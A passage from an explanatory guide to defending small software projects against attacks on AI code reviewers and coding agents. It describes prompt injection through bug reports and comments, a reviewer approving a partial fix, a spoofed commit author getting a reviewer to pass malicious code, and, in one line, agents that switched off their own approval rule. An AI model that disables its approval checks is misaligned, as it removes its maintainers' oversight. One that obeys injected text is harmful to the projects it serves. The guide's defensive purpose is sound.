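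A case from Gong and colleagues illustrates this limit. They submitted a vulnerable change to SEND, a package that serves files much as the file library does. The AI reviewer found that visitors could reach a neighbouring folder and asked for a stricter check, which they added. The reviewer then ran its own tests, confirmed that the requests it had reported no longer worked, and approved the change. But the code still followed symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere, so visitors could still read files outside the folder. A better test would have checked whether visitors could read any outside file by any route.

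Ordinary tests are less useful because they check whether the program works as intended. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that such tests don't reliably reveal flaws planted in an agent's repairs.

Exploit tests take a lot of work to prepare. Gong and colleagues started with 11,873 published vulnerabilities and had only 324 candidates left after requiring, among other things, that both the vulnerable and the repaired version could be built and tested. They accepted an exploit only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. Running a stranger's code is also dangerous, so the tests need an isolated machine with no passwords stored on it.

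A small project can still apply the same rule to its own history by keeping one exploit test for each flaw it repairs. Many of the experimental attacks on AI reviewers reversed an old repair, and such a test would catch the reversal however the attacker described the change. The attacker could delete the test in the same change, so the server should run the tests from the main branch.

Another possible defence is to hide the reviewer's reasons, since attackers use them to revise their changes, but this would also hurt honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents revised 100 correctly rejected patches. The agents solved the problem 8% of the time when told only the verdict and 21% of the time when given an explanation. Hiding the reasons also fails if the attacker can run the same tool privately. A fairer rule is to have a person take over after two or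 three rejections.

### Treating a missing answer as a failure

A fail-closed gate holds an item whenever a check returns no result. Cohen recommends this for AI package scanners: a refusal should count as no result, and the file should go to a static analyser, an isolated test machine or a person. The same rule should cover crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers. In Cloudflare's experiment, some advanced models responded to 1,000 or more planted notices with garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict.

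Holding every package that gets no verdict creates work for reviewers, and an attacker can deliberately add to it. If a registry scans 2,000 packages a day and 0.5% get no verdict, someone must check 10. An attacker who uploads 200 packages full of forbidden subjects raises that to 210. Automatic checks should therefore run before a person reviews the package. Another vendor's model may also be able to read the file, as some could in Cohen's test.

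Cohen adds that text written to manipulate a scanner is itself a reason for suspicion. A scanner can hold a package that contains such text without relying on the model's verdict. Holding the package is better than deleting it, because security researchers also publish harmless packages that contain such text as examples.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Filters that look for malicious text are a weak first layer of defence for coding agents. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) tested two on misleading bug reports meant to make an agent write vulnerable repairs. For one agent, a filter for harmful content was right 51% of the time and flagged almost none of the attacks. A language model acting as a judge was right 62% of the time but needed extra computation. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* found that even Claude Sonnet 4.6 with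 detailed instructions struggled to spot such reports, partly because the harmful request often looked like routine maintenance.

According to Maloyan and Namiot, the security non-profit OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. In its 2025 guidance, NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. Under that assumption, the safest course is to limit the damage a successful injection can do.

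A **sandbox** is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only the files and network addresses that its task requires. A planted request for cloud passwords fails because the sandbox contains none. But a sandbox doesn't make the agent's output safe. Liu and colleagues found that an agent without command-line access can still write the attacker's commands into the project's code. Malware can also send stolen data to a permitted address. The Nx malware uploaded it to GitHub, which most developers would have to permit.

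**Narrow credentials** limit the damage if the sandbox fails. An agent that sorts issues needs permission to read the project and label issues, and nothing else. A job that reads strangers' text should also share no files with a job that publishes releases, because a shared cache exposed Cline's publishing credentials. These restrictions require some extra setup and make builds slower.

**Human approval** works best for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release, sending data to a new address or changing the agent's own settings. If an agent performs 200 actions a day and 5 are of this kind, a developer can read those 5 requests carefully, but someone who must approve all 200 will soon do so by habit. The agent must also be unable to change the approval rule. Agents at Bashi AI sometimes switched theirs off.

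Some designs go further and stop untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software then checks where each piece of data came from before it allows an action. Maloyan and Namiot credit CaMeL with provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. This design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. A coding agent often has to read a file before it can decide what to do next, so the separation would be harder to maintain.

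### Waiting for packages and checking their origin

A team can avoid much malware by not installing new package versions immediately. The six Hades packages that Raj described, the malicious Nx versions and the unauthorised Cline release all became unavailable within about eight hours. A team that waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided all of them. Waiting can work even if nobody else installs the package first, because security companies scan new versions as they appear.

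Waiting to install new package versions does little against malware that goes unnoticed for months or a planted vulnerability that looks like an ordinary mistake. It also delays security fixes. A project can make an exception for versions that fix a published vulnerability, provided a maintainer checks the notice in a trusted database instead of relying on the package's own description.

Signed provenance is a digitally signed statement of which source code and build server produced a package. A package manager can check it before installation. An attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from a private computer can't produce a valid statement for the project's usual build server. Provenance would also have made the xz attack harder, because a build directly from the repository would have left out the file that Jia Tan added to the release archives.

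Provenance shows only where a package came from. If a maintainer merges a flaw, the flawed release still gets a valid signature, and so does a malicious release from a build server that an attacker controls.

Signatures can also protect reviews. SC Media reports that the security company Manifold Security got a Claude-based reviewer to approve malicious code by giving a commit the name and email address of a trusted developer. Git, which records changes, lets anyone enter any name. A signed commit lets software check that the author holds a particular key, although a stolen key would still pass. A project should do that check outside the model.

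### A configuration for a small project

Suppose three volunteers have a few hours a week to maintain the file library on GitHub and publish it on npm. They use a coding agent and an AI reviewer. The following setup is a suggestion based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Layer | Setting | Attacks it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and static analyser | Run on every outside change, on an isolated server without credentials, with tests from the main branch | Reversed repairs, common flaws, false comments | Flaws that no test or rule covers |
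| AI reviewer | Runs once with comments and the description and once without; receives the analyser's findings; only advises | Accidental flaws, false claims of safety | Misleading names, dead branches, code revised to satisfy the reviewer |
| Missing results | Any refusal, crash or timeout blocks the merge until a maintainer looks | Text that triggers refusals, oversized files | Submissions meant to waste the maintainers' time |
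| Human review | One maintainer approves each outside change; two approve changes to file access, tests, build scripts or instructions for AI tools | Persuasive descriptions, planted rules files | A flaw that people also miss |
| Coding agent | Works in a sandbox without publishing credentials; never starts automatically on a stranger's issue | Prompt injection that steals secrets or runs commands | Malicious code that the agent writes into the project |
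| Dependencies | Exact versions in a lock file, a seven-day wait, installation scripts off by default | Malware that researchers find quickly | Malware found later, planted vulnerabilities |
| Releases | Built from the repository on a clean server with no shared cache, with signed provenance and a second person's approval | Stolen tokens, files added to an archive | Flaws already merged, a compromised build server |

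To see how the layers work together, suppose an attacker submits a path traversal and claims in a comment that another function checks the file name. The AI reviewer may accept the comment on the first pass but report the flaw on the second, and the maintainer can use the disagreement to see where to look. If both passes miss the flaw, the project's own test requests a file outside the folder and receives it, so the merge fails. If the attacker closes that route but leaves one through symbolic links, as in the SEND case, the change passes unless someone has written a test for links or a maintainer thinks of them.

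The second AI pass doubles the cost of each review and will produce more false alarms. Requiring two maintainers for sensitive files can delay a repair by days when one of them is away. If the volunteers can't do everything, they should start with the release rules, the lock file and the agent's permissions. These take an afternoon or two to set up, need little attention afterwards and work even when an attacker has fooled a model.

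No setting in the table protects users from a maintainer who is the attacker. Someone like Jia Tan could write a weak test, approve an accomplice's change and sign the release with a valid key. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder only if that person reads the code.
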